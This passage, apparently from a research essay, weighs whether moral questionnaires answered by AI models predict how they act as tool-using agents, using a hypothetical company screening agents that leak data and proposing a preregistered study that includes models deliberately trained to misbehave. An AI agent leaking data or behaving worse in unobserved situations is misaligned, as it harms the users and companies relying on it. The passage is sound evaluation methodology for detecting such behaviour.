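Even at .40, the company misses most of the leakers, and the agents that pass are only slightly safer than the full group. It would have to inspect more than half of its agents to find nine of the ten leakers. But if it can inspect only 100 agents, finding four leakers is much better than finding one, so the questionnaire would be worth using to choose which agents to inspect.

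The correlations in the example are with an underlying tendency to leak, which nobody can observe directly. Because only 1% of the agents leak, the same scores would correlate with actual leaking at just .05 and .11. A questionnaire that correlated at .20 with such a rare act would be a much better screening tool than the one in the middle column.

Direct tests could do better than questionnaires if they were realistic enough. If an agent leaked data in 5% of trials, 100 trials would expose it more than 99% of the time. If it leaked data once in 10,000 trials, even 1,000 trials would expose it less than 10% of the time. Very rare failures are therefore hard to find with either method, so a company would have to rely more on limiting what agents can do.

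### A study that would settle more

A better study would start with about 50 models from as many developers as possible, with no more than one or two from each family. Each model would answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a set of questions matched to particular acts, such as whether it would tell a customer about a billing error that favors the company it works for. Taubenfeld and colleagues offer a good way to write these questions. They built scenarios directly from questionnaire statements and had people check that the actions expressed them.

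Matching the topic may not be enough. When Contreras asked 25 models about the same habits with rating scales and with multiple-choice scenarios, the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −.07). The study should therefore include both formats and report their results separately.

The researchers would then observe each model as an agent with tools in at least 30 different situations, in conversations separate from the questionnaire. Where possible, they would use computer records to score what the agent did, such as whether it sent a refund. Human raters would check any outcome that required judgment. To find out whether the questionnaire is worth its cost, the researchers would also spend the same amount on a few direct trials and see which method better predicted the agent's behavior in the remaining situations.

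Before collecting data, the researchers would publish which scale should predict which acts, in what direction and how strongly, and what result would count as failure. Otherwise, with five moral scales and 30 situations, they could choose among 150 correlations, and chance alone would make seven or eight of them significant.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest also testing the questionnaire on models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly in a known way. A questionnaire that can't distinguish these from ordinary models has failed, but passing is easy because ordinary models differ much less from one another. Researchers should leave the specially trained models out of the main correlation. As *Direct Selection* explains, adding extreme cases inflates a correlation, just as restricting the range shrinks it.

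Asking people the same matched questions and later giving them comparable choices would also be valuable, because it would replace the inferred human ranges with a measured one.

With 50 independent models, the study would have slightly more than 80% power to detect a correlation of .40. If the observed correlation were .10, the confidence interval would run from −.18 to .37, so a true correlation of .40 would be unlikely but .20 would still be quite possible. Testing each model in 200 situations would give 80% power to detect a correlation of .20 within each model, allowing a much more precise estimate of how well a model's answers identify the situations in which it behaves worse.
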